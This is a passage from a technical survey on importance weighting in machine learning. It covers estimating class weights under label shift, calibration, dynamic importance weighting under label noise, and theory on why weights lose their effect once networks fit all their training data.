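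This fits the earlier result on merged examples, since under label shift merging images of the same class loses no information about the weights. Black-box shift estimation is in effect static importance weighting with the predicted class as the feature, so it is enough to train a classifier, estimate the weights from it, and retrain once with those weights.

### What a weak classifier costs

A poor classifier still makes the weights less precise. Suppose it recognises only 15% of the B's and mistakes 10% of the A's for B's. If the test images changed from all A's to all B's, the share of predicted B's would rise only from 10% to 15%. Small sampling errors in that share therefore become large errors in the weights.

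With 1,000 held-out training images and 1,000 test images, the standard error of B's weight is about 0.75 for the original classifier and 4.3 for the weaker one. The true weight is 5, so the second estimate is almost useless. If C is known exactly, estimating B's weight as precisely as 100 labelled test images would allow takes about 360 unlabelled ones with the original classifier and about 17,500 with the weaker one.

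The error bound of Lipton and colleagues reflects this because it is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of C, which is the least that the predicted shares can move when the weights move by a distance of 1. This value is 0.055 for the first classifier and 0.0055 for the second. Their algorithm leaves all the weights at 1 if the value is too small. It also replaces negative weights with 0, because with a negative weight, mistakes would lower the training loss.

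This can happen in the 90/10 task, because a classifier trained mostly on A's may never predict B. The second row of C is then zero, and the equations have no unique solution. The method can still work if we average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions. Suppose the classifier gives B an average probability of 8% on A's and 28% on B's. If the average over the test images is 18%, halfway between the two, then half of the images are B's.

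#### Shrinking the weights towards 1

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, estimate θ = w − 1, the departure from equal weights, and penalise its size:

minimise ‖Cθ − (m − C1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖

Here C1 is the vector of predicted shares in training, and Δ allows for the sampling error in C. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. In the 90/10 task, λ = 1/2 would turn the true weights into 7/9 and 3. Like flattening, this adds some bias but improves stability.

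Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested different values of λ, which controls how strongly the weights are applied, on MNIST with 1,000 training images and five of the ten digits made rare. Training without weights gave the best classifier when there were very few test images. Partial weighting was best with about 10 to 500 test images, and full weighting was best above 1,000. When the black-box classifier was better, full weighting started to help with fewer test images. They caution that unweighted training sometimes beat both their method and black-box shift estimation, and that real data usually violate the label shift assumption.

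#### How uncertain are the weights?

Treating estimated weights as exact can mislead, even when the estimates are unbiased. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, used estimated weights to build sets of labels that should contain the right label 90% of the time. With 100 labelled training examples and 100 unlabelled test examples, the sets contained the right label well under 90% of the time.

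To address this, Li and colleagues put a confidence interval around every entry of C and m, then find the smallest and largest value of each weight compatible with all the intervals. This is a linear program, so standard software solves it quickly. They proved that the resulting ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method that solves the equations with intervals in place of numbers.

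They can still be wide. For the 90/10 task, with the first classifier and 1,000 images of each kind, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.7 to 9.6 for B's weight at a joint confidence level of 95%. The usual large-sample approximation gives 3.5 to 6.5 for that weight alone. The first range is wider because its guarantee covers both weights and holds at any sample size.

### Maximum likelihood and calibration

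Counting predictions treats an image that is 51% likely to be a B like one that is 99% likely. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Their method starts from the training proportions and repeats two steps:

1. For each test image, multiply the classifier's probability of each class by that class's current weight (its estimated test share divided by its training share), and rescale the results to add up to 1.
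2. Average these adjusted probabilities over the test images to get new class shares.

If the first classifier from the 90/10 task is calibrated, it gives B a probability of 40% when it predicts B (0.06/0.15) and 4.7% when it predicts A. The estimated share of B's in the test data then starts at 10%, rises to 17%, 25%, 32% and 37%, and eventually reaches 50%.

This procedure is also circular, since the class shares depend on the adjusted probabilities and the probabilities depend on the shares. But the classifier stays fixed, and the steps move towards the class shares that make the test images most likely. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this likelihood is a concave function of the shares, so the procedure can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

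The last round of step 1 also gives corrected predictions, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. For the image that is equally typical of A and B, the weights correct the probability of B from 10% to 50%. Class weights can lose their effect when a large network trains with them, and correcting the predictions also avoids this problem.

#### Why calibration matters

The method treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate, so they have to be calibrated. Among training-distribution images that get a 70% probability of being B's, 70% should be B's, but neural networks are often overconfident.

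*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for two overlapping classes that are equally common in training, the error in the estimated shares is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. Suppose a classifier is right 84% of the time on each class but always reports 95% confidence. If one class makes up 90% of the test data, the method estimates its share at about 80%, and more test data won't help. Black-box shift estimation would get this case right because it uses the classifier's measured error rates rather than its reported confidence.

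The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out training data. Alexandari and colleagues found that this leaves some classes with probabilities that are too high on average, and others too low. They added one constant per class to correct it. On CIFAR-10, with a severe shift and 8,000 images each for calibration and testing, the median squared errors of the weights (in thousandths) were:

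| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| Black-box shift estimation, with probabilities | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Regularised estimator, with probabilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Adding the constants changed maximum likelihood from by far the worst of the three estimators to generally the best, although the regularised estimator still had a lower error on CIFAR-100 under the mildest shift with 10,000 images (0.073 against 0.088). Correcting the predictions raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 6 points under the severe shift and by about 0.8 points under the mildest.

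Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage of maximum likelihood to finer calibrated probabilities. The confusion matrix also calibrates a classifier, but very coarsely, because it gives all images with the same predicted class the same probabilities. When they ran maximum likelihood on those coarse probabilities, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation, so the choice between solving equations and maximising a likelihood hardly matters.

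*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) treats calibrated maximum likelihood as the strongest existing method and reports a more accurate estimator on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new estimator also works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### When the features have to change as well

All these methods assume label shift. If this assumption holds for the images, it also holds for any fixed features computed from them. But it fails when the training images are computer renderings and the test images are photographs, because a rendered car and a photographed car differ in almost every pixel.

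*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes a weaker assumption than label shift. It requires a feature map under which the features of cars have the same distribution in both sets, even though the pixels don't. A fixed classifier is unlikely to provide such a map, so the network has to learn it.

A common way to learn such features is to train the network until a second network can't tell training features from test features. This goes wrong when the class proportions differ. In the 90/10 task, identical feature distributions would make the classifier predict B equally often in training and testing. A classifier with no training errors would therefore label 10% of the test images B when 50% of them are B, so it would misclassify at least 40% of the test images.

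Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore match the test features to the weighted training features, and use the same class weights in the classification loss. They estimate the weights from the network's predictions by minimising ‖m − Cw‖² over non-negative weights that average 1. The dependency is then circular again, because the weights are correct if the features satisfy label shift, and the network needs correct weights to learn such features.

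The loop can also preserve errors in the weights. (This is an inference from the formulas, not a result in the paper.) Suppose the network at first recognises 90% of the test A's but only 30% of the test B's. It labels 20% of the test images B, and solving C w = m gives B a weight of 2 instead of 5. If the network then trains until the test features match the weighted training features, its test predictions have exactly the shares that the weights imply, so re-estimating the weight of B gives 2 again. If the classes are well separated, at least 30% of the test images are then B's with the features of A's.

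Lipton and colleagues proposed checking for label shift by comparing the weighted training features with the test features. The check can't detect this mistake, because the network has been trained to make those features match. The theory of Tachet des Combes and colleagues rules out the mistake only under a further condition, for instance that each class occupies its own region of the feature space in both training and testing. Verifying that condition requires labelled test examples, and with enough of those one could count how many belong to each class.

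Their weighted versions of three existing methods outperformed the originals, most clearly when the class proportions were very different, so the loop often works in practice. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, also from 2020, starts from the same difficulty. It observes that in a learned feature space, the class proportions and the data within each class usually both change, and it estimates the test proportions while matching the classes of the two sets.

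### Continuous targets

If the target is a number, such as a person's age, there is no longer a short list of weights. The weight is an unknown function w(y), and the counterpart of C w = m is

q(x) / p(x) = ∫ w(y) · p(y given x) dy

The right-hand side is the average weight of the ages that a person in photograph x might have. This average can stay almost the same when the individual weights change. If photographs reveal age only to within five years, for example, doubling the weight of 40-year-olds and removing the 41-year-olds would hardly change the distribution of photographs. Many different weight functions therefore fit the data almost equally well, as they do when C is nearly singular.

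In *Learning under Target Shift*, Liu and Guo (2026) solve this equation using kernels on x and y and a penalty that favours smooth weight functions. They prove that the error in the estimated weights falls as n to the power −ι/(2ι + 2), where ι measures how smooth the true weight function is, and that no method can do better in general. For ι = 1, halving this error takes 16 times as much data, compared with about four times as much when estimating a fixed number of class weights. With enough data to estimate the weights, the final regression learns as fast as ordinary kernel regression without shift; otherwise, the error in the weights dominates.

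The kernels are fixed in advance, so the theory involves no circular dependency. For photographs, though, a kernel on raw pixels has the weakness described in the first section, and the natural replacement is again features from a trained network. The equation remains valid when any fixed features replace x. The features only have to retain enough information about y to distinguish different weight functions.

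## How much do the iterative methods gain over classic importance weighting?

In 2020 experiments by Fang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, dynamic importance weighting was 36 points more accurate than classic importance weighting. That gap overstates the benefit of the new method, because classic importance weighting did far worse in this test than no weighting at all. The gain over unweighted training was about 11 points.

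### Label noise in 2020

Fang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training images) and ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (50,000 each). The wrong labels were either always the next class (pair noise) or spread evenly over the other classes (symmetric noise). The validation set was 1,000 correctly labelled images, which also stayed in the training data. They ran each experiment five times.

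The table gives mean test accuracy in percent. The figures for the simpler baselines come from the appendix of *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*. The static and dynamic methods in the table match loss values.

| Data and noise | Validation set only | No weights | Random weights | Classic | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% pair | 71.1 | 76.9 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
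| Fashion-MNIST, 40% symmetric | 73.6 | 77.1 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% symmetric | 73.6 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% pair | 45.6 | 77.8 | 83.2 | 45.0 | 80.5 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 45.6 | 69.6 | 76.9 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 46.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% pair | 10.8 | 50.2 | 48.7 | 10.9 | 45.4 | 53.9 |
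| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 10.8 | 46.3 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 47.4 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 10.8 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 41.7 | 49.1 |

Dynamic importance weighting beat unweighted training in all nine settings, by 4 to 14 points.

On the CIFAR sets, classic importance weighting scored almost the same as training on the validation set alone. A likely reason, which the paper doesn't mention, is that it gave nearly all the weight to the validation images. Those images are also in the training data, and in raw pixels a photograph closely resembles its own copy and hardly anything else, so kernel mean matching with a narrow kernel would put most of the weight on the copies. Because each weight was limited to 10, this explanation also requires a loose constraint on the average weight. On Fashion-MNIST, where two T-shirts can be nearly identical pixel by pixel, classic importance weighting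 beat unweighted training by 3 to 6 points.

Random weights matched much of the new method's gain on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution and replaced negative values with zero, so about half the examples got no weight. These weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, yet they raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and dynamic importance weighting added only another 1 to 5. Random weights presumably slow the memorising of wrong labels, much as dropout does. On CIFAR-100 they lowered accuracy, and dynamic importance weighting beat them by 5 to 14 points.

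#### Features or updating?

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the iterative method beat classic importance weighting by 36 points. Using a classifier's features accounts for 32 of those points, and updating the weights accounts for the other 4. But most of the 32 points only make up for classic importance weighting doing worse than unweighted training. The static method, which uses the features without updating the weights, beat unweighted training by 6.8 points, and updating added 4.0.

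The split is quite different on the other two data sets. On Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise, updating made no real difference, and the static method was slightly ahead at 40% noise. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, the static method gained only 1.1 points over no weights, and updating added 6.3. With pair noise on CIFAR-100, static weights were 4.8 points worse than none. This makes sense if the quality of the first classifier matters. A network trained without weights gets about half of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong, so many correctly labelled images have high losses too, and static weights based on those losses stay inaccurate.

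For CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, Fang and colleagues also compared the variants described earlier:

| Version | Hidden-layer outputs | Loss values |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 65.6 | 76.4 |
| Dynamic, fixed features | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Dynamic, updated features | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| Dynamic, pretrained and updated features | 78.8 | 80.1 |

With hidden-layer outputs, static weights were worse than none (69.6), but re-matching the same frozen features in every mini-batch gained 12.6 points. The copies may again be one cause, because matching all the data at once lets weight collect on the validation images, whereas a training batch and a validation batch seldom contain the same photograph. This fits the result on CIFAR-100, where static weights from hidden-layer outputs scored 11.7%, close to the 10.8% from the validation set alone. Random variation in the weights from batch to batch may also have helped,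 given how well purely random weights did.

### Label shift, where the true weights are known

To create label shift, Fang and colleagues made two of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, bags and ankle boots, rare in the training set. It had 4,000 images of each common class and either 40 or 20 of each rare class. The validation set had ten images per class, and the 1,000 test images were spread evenly over the classes. With 40 training images per rare class, the true weight is 0.802 for an image from a common class and 80.2 for one from a rare class.

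| Weights | Accuracy at 100 to 1 (%) | Accuracy at 200 to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48 | 79.12 |
| Random | 83.11 | 79.38 |
| Classic | 83.45 | 80.25 |
| Dynamic | 84.02 | 81.37 |
| True | 83.29 | 80.22 |

At 100 to 1, the true weights were no better than no weights. The differences in that column are all smaller than one point, and the standard deviations over the five runs are between one and two points. Accuracy on this task therefore says very little about whether a method has found the right weights. If the half-point lead of dynamic importance weighting is real, it can't come from being closer to the true weights, since the true weights themselves didn't produce it. (Why correct weights can fail to change a deep network is the subject of the next section.)

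Fang and colleagues also measured how far each method's weights were from the true weights, which is a better test. At 100 to 1, the mean absolute error was 1.10 for classic importance weighting and 0.45 for the dynamic method. The root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily, was 10.19 for the classic method and 3.19 for the dynamic one.

The paper doesn't report the error of setting every weight to 1, which is a useful baseline for these numbers. With weights of 1, the 32,000 common training images are each off by 0.198 and the 80 rare ones by 79.2, which gives a mean absolute error of 0.40 and a root mean square error of 3.96. Compared with this baseline, the dynamic weights had a slightly higher mean absolute error and a somewhat lower root mean square error. Classic importance weighting was much worse on both. At 200 to 1, the dynamic method did better, with a root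 mean square error of 3.67 against 5.63 for weights of 1.

Still, the dynamic method did find the direction of the shift. An overall error of 3.19 is possible only if the rare images had an average weight of at least 16, well below 80 but also well above 1.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Fang and colleagues' paper asked why it had no baseline that counts labels in the training and validation sets. The last row of the table is in effect that baseline. It shows the results with the true weights, which counting would have recovered exactly because the validation set had ten images of each class.

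In 2026, Fang and colleagues repeated the test with half of the classes rare. The original dynamic method reached 78.1% accuracy at 50 to 1 and 74.2% at 100 to 1. The accelerated variants were within about a point of those results and took roughly a third of the time. Fang and colleagues didn't report results for training without weights or with the true weights, so the experiment shows that the acceleration reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show that weighting helped.

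### Larger networks and ImageNet

The label-noise experiments of 2026 used LeNet-5 again on Fashion-MNIST, but ResNet-18, a wider network than ResNet-32, on the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-1K. Each setting had three runs. Training lasted 400 passes over the data (300 on ImageNet-1K), and the reported accuracy is the average over the last ten passes. These are the results with 40% symmetric noise, in percent:

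| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 62.9 | 62.9 | 38.7 | 57.7 |
| Random weights | 73.5 | 82.7 | 53.6 | not reported |
| Dynamic | 89.6 | 85.4 | 61.4 | too slow to finish |
| Accelerated, kernel mean matching | 88.9 | 86.7 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| Accelerated, KLIEP | 89.2 | 87.1 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Accelerated, least squares | 89.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
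| Accelerated, Wasserstein-1 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |

The accelerated method matched or beat the original in most settings, so solving the matching problem exactly in every batch had improved results very little. The KLIEP variant was the most reliable and least squares the least. On CIFAR-100 with pair noise, least squares scored 52.5%, below the 55.8% for random weights.

Random weights again did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. With 30% pair noise, they reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the original dynamic method and 87.9% to 89.2% for the accelerated variants. With 40% symmetric noise, random weights improved accuracy by 20 points over no weights, while the best variant improved it by 24.

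ImageNet-1K is the most demanding test, with 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. Fang and colleagues used 20,000 clean images as the validation set, or about 20 per class. The best variant raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.9%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of the network's five guesses is right, rose from 78.9% to 84.8%. A gain of 8 points is impressive at this scale, but without a result for random weights, we can't tell how much of it depends on the weights being right.

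The long training also weakens the unweighted baseline, because a large network has plenty of time to memorise wrong labels over 400 passes. Neither paper includes a baseline that stops training when accuracy on the clean validation images peaks, which would use the same data and take little compute.

#### Running time

On ImageNet-1K, one pass took 12 minutes without weights, 16 minutes with the accelerated method and 5.7 hours with the original dynamic method. At those rates, 300 passes would take 2.6, 3.4 and 71 days. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, a pass took 18 seconds without weights, 39 to 68 seconds with the accelerated variants and 110 seconds with the original method.

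Part of the saving comes purely from more efficient code. The original code set up the loading of validation data again for every mini-batch, which took 57% of the processor time in a profile on ImageNet-1K. Fixing this reduced the time for ten mini-batches from 76 to 23 seconds. Replacing the exact solution with a single gradient step reduced it to 7.5 seconds, and moving that step to the GPU reduced it to 3.4.

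#### Hidden layers against losses

On CIFAR-10, every accelerated variant did better with loss values than with hidden-layer outputs. The advantage was between 0.8 and 1.9 points with KLIEP. With kernel mean matching, it was 0.6 points under pair noise and more than 5 under symmetric noise.

With the Wasserstein-1 distance, the difference was over 20 points. When it used hidden-layer outputs, the Wasserstein-1 variant scored 67.5%, 63.1% and 56.3% in the three noise settings, about the same as training without weights (67.8%, 62.9% and 57.1%), so its weights evidently had no useful effect.

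### Can ten images be enough?

The most striking result of 2026 concerns the size of the validation set. Fang and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 images to 100 and then to 10, on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 61.0 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Accelerated, kernel mean matching | 82.1 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Accelerated, KLIEP | 86.1 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
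| Accelerated, least squares | 65.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Accelerated, Wasserstein-1 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

With ten images, the original dynamic method did slightly worse than using no weights (62.9%), and accelerated kernel mean matching did about as well as random weights (82.7%). But KLIEP and the Wasserstein-1 variant lost almost nothing.

Ten images are too few to estimate a density ratio in any detail. If 10% of correctly labelled images are hard and have a high loss, a sample of ten will contain no hard images 35% of the time, and the estimator will then have no data on them.

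The formula for KLIEP suggests why it works anyway. The weight is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the validation losses, and Fang and colleagues set the width of the bumps to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Once the network classifies most clean images confidently, the ten validation losses are all close to zero and the bumps merge into one. An example with a loss of 0.5 then gets 61% of the weight of an example with zero loss, one with a loss of 1 gets 14%, and one with a loss of 4.5 gets practically none. If 60% of the training examples have losses near zero and the rest have high ones, the constraint that the weights average 1 sets the low-loss weights to 1/0.6, or 5/3, which is their true weight.

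So the weights are right, but the ten images contributed very little to them. The kernel width sets the shape of the weight function, and the constraint sets its scale. Replacing the ten real losses with zeros should work about as well. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would be easy.

The least-squares variant supports this reading. It uses the same kind of bumps, but with a width of 0.01, so ten validation losses produce ten narrow spikes, and most of the training examples between them get almost no weight. Its accuracy with ten images was 65%. The two variants also differ in their objectives and constraints, so the width may not be the whole explanation. The Wasserstein-1 variant gained nothing from another 990 images, as we would expect if all it needs to learn is that high losses are bad.

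Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, started from an existing method in which a small network computes each example's weight from its loss alone. That method trains the network to improve the classifier's performance on 1,000 images with clean labels. Ghosh and Lan used 1,000 images with noisy labels instead, and scored the classifier on them with the mean absolute error. They proved that with this loss, evenly spread label noise only rescales the average gradient, without changing its direction. On CIFAR-10 with 40% such noise, accuracy was 90.8% with the noisy images and 90.4% with clean ones. On CIFAR-100 it was 70.8% and 70.4%.

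The noisy images had the same kind of label noise as the training data, so a density-ratio estimator comparing the two samples would have returned a ratio of 1 everywhere. Good loss-based weights for this kind of noise therefore don't require a sample from the test distribution. This doesn't prove that the accelerated method works the same way, but it makes the simple explanation much more plausible. With ten validation images, the 86% most likely comes from discarding high-loss examples.

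Discarding high-loss examples does little harm under label noise, because the true weights do roughly the same thing. It would do serious harm under label shift, because a classifier trained mostly on common classes has high losses on the rare ones, which need more weight. The 2020 method did raise the weights of rare images under label shift, so it was doing more than discarding high-loss examples. But it used a hundred validation images and a different estimator, and nobody has reported the ten-image test under label shift.

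### Features learned without labels

Most of the published results for these methods come from the group that invented them. *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. It reimplemented dynamic importance weighting and five other methods for label noise, using features from SimCLR. SimCLR trains a network without labels by making the features of two altered versions of the same photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar. Wrong labels can't bias these features, and the features don't depend on the classifier, so there is no circular dependency between the weights and the classifier.

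On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric label noise, dynamic importance weighting originally reached 80.4% accuracy when training from scratch. It reached 90.8% with frozen features and a single linear layer trained on top, and 94.5% when the features were trained too. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 53.7%, 64.0% and 74.9%. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the version that also trained the features still reached 94.0%.

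Not all of this improvement is due to how the features were learned, because the SimCLR network also produces 2,048 features per image, compared with 64 for the original ResNet-32. The comparison is also sound only at 40% symmetric noise, because Nodet and colleagues list the original result for 50% symmetric noise as a 60% result, and the one for 30% pair noise as a 40% result.

On the frozen features, all six methods scored between 90.0% and 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. Some of them don't estimate a density ratio, including one that only uses a more robust loss function. Once the features are good, the choice of method seems to matter very little on this task. Nodet and colleagues didn't report unweighted training on the same features, so it's unclear whether weighting helped at all. The choice mattered more on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the labels were replaced by those of a similar class.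 With frozen features, dynamic importance weighting scored 49.0% there, and the best of the six methods scored 58.6%.

For label noise on photographs, a good feature map from elsewhere helped far more than updating the weights, which added 4 to 6 points over static weights on the CIFAR sets with 40% noise. But adjusting the features during weighted training still added 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100, so letting the classifier and its features improve together has some value.

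### Shifts that the experiments leave out

Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 paper tests covariate shift on its own, although loss values are weakest as features under that kind of shift. Both papers use only artificial shifts and image data, which another reviewer of Fang and colleagues' paper had already criticised in 2020.

The artificial noise is probably too easy to handle. In all these experiments, the chance that an image gets a wrong label depends only on its class. Human annotators mostly mislabel ambiguous images, which tend to have high losses even when their labels are correct. With human errors, a high loss would therefore be a much poorer sign of a wrong label, and a method that discards high-loss examples would lose many of the most informative ones.

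Both papers also consider only shifts where the training data cover everything that occurs in testing. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) reports an experiment on MNIST without such coverage, in which dynamic importance weighting scored 76.0% with 20% label noise, while training on the validation set alone scored 79.9%.

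## Do the weights still matter once a network fits all its training data?

Importance weighting matters most when a model has to fit some examples worse to fit others better, like the straight line fitted to a cubic. A large network may not face this tradeoff. Once it gives every training example the right label with near certainty, every loss is close to zero, and multiplying a loss by 5 or 5/9 hardly changes it. Even perfect weights might then have no effect, which could explain why the true weights brought no improvement in the label-shift test of Fang and colleagues.

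### The fading effect

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of each. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs rose with the weight on dogs. The differences between weightings then shrank, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights.

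The differently weighted networks also mostly agreed on individual images, even though the relative weight of the two classes varied by a factor of 65,536. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer, compared with about 60% for coin flips. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. That figure isn't quite comparable with the 82%, because each weighting's answer was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes much of the random variation.

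The importance weights still affected the network's predictions after it fitted every training example, often for much longer. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, its predictions depended on the weights for over 100 passes through the training data. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

Byrd and Lipton also varied the training in several ways:

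- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect.
- Dropout didn't restore it.
- A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, still showed an effect after 1,000 passes. Without batch normalisation the effect vanished. They had no firm explanation for this.
- Removing some of the images of one class shifted the predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back.
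- Flipping 5% of the labels in each class made no real difference. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the class weights still had little effect.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with seven weightings, three runs each and 500 passes. The effect of the weights had disappeared by about pass 230. L2 regularisation restored some of it when the classes were equally common but not when one was rare, which is the case that matters in practice. Vo also tested covariate shift by changing the mix of cats and dogs within a class of animals. Test accuracy was about 50% with or without weights, no better than guessing between two classes, so this test provides little evidence about weighting.

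### Why the effect fades

Two training points are enough to show the mechanism. Put an A at x = −1 and a B at x = 1, and let the classifier compute the score ax + b, where a positive score means B. The margin of an example is its score in the direction of the correct label, so it is a − b for the A and a + b for the B. When a correct prediction has a large margin m, its cross-entropy is almost exactly e⁻ᵐ. With the weights from the 90/10 task, the loss is then

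5/9 · e^−(a − b) + 5 · e^−(a + b)

Neither term reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising a, while b settles near ½ ln 9, or 1.1, which balances the two terms. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/a. When a is 5, the boundary is at −0.22, farther from the B than from the A, which is the weights' intended effect. When a is 10, it is at −0.11, and as a keeps growing it approaches 0, where it would be without weights.

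The same thing happens with more points. Multiplying e⁻ᵐ by a weight w is equivalent to subtracting ln w from the margin, and a fixed subtraction matters less as the margins grow. In the limit, a linear classifier reaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest points of either class. This boundary depends on the points' positions, not their weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the same point, and copies don't move the boundary.

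The result is different if the A has a weight of exactly zero, because only the second term of the loss remains. If a and b start at zero, they rise together, and the boundary stays at x = −1, on top of the A. With a weight of one in a million, the boundary would eventually return to x = 0.

The weights can take a very long time to stop mattering, because a grows only with the logarithm of the training time. In the example, reaching a = 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching a = 5. A network can therefore fit all its training data and still be far from the limit in which the weights don't matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, list this slowness among the limitations of the maximum-margin account.

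### What the theorems require

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction for any fixed weights between 1/M and M, where M is any number above 1. The distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. The weights affect only the constant multiplying 1/log t, which is smaller when the points nearest the boundary have the largest weights. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights permanently affect the solution for the part that can't be separated.

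Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for neural networks. Their theorem covers networks without bias terms, trained with an L2-style penalty whose strength shrinks towards zero. For these networks, the smallest margin (relative to the size of the parameters) approaches the largest possible value whatever the importance weights are. This doesn't prove that the weights have no effect on predictions, because two networks could have the same smallest margin and disagree on test images.

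Neither result covers weights that change during training, as in dynamic importance weighting. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) does. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Its argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. If training fits every label, it therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights, although the weights affect the path it takes.

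They extended this to very wide networks, where the difference between weighted and unweighted training shrinks to zero as the width grows. The conditions differ from one result to the next:

| Result | Model and loss | Condition on the weights | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | linear, cross-entropy, separable data | fixed, between 1/M and M | maximum-margin boundary |
| Zhai and colleagues | linear or very wide network, squared loss | may change, but each settles at a positive value | same predictions as without weights |
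| Zhai and colleagues | linear, cross-entropy | may change, but each eventually stays above a positive number | maximum-margin boundary, if the model fits all the data and its direction settles |
| Wang and colleagues | linear, a loss that falls more slowly than cross-entropy | fixed and positive | boundary depends on the weights |

All of these results describe training that goes on forever. The result for wide networks is also limited, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, by its assumption that the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Ordinary networks learn their features during training, and they do much of that learning early, while the importance weights still have an effect. The features might preserve some of that effect, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

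Xu and colleagues also considered training a second model, which outputs the weights, together with the classifier to minimise the same weighted loss. They conjectured that the weights would all converge to one constant, and this happened in a small experiment. The constant is presumably the lowest weight allowed, for the same reason that weights trained on the classifier's loss can collapse to zero.

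### Why label noise is different

These theorems require weights to stay positive, so they don't contradict the gains from dynamic importance weighting under label noise. Giving a wrongly labelled example its true weight of 0 removes it from the training data, so the network has different labels to fit. Removing images of one class affected the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks for the same reason, since removing an image is the same as giving it a weight of 0.

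Under label shift, every class that occurs in testing has a positive weight, and under covariate shift, so does every training input that can occur in testing. Weighting these examples changes how much each one counts, but the network still has to fit all of them.

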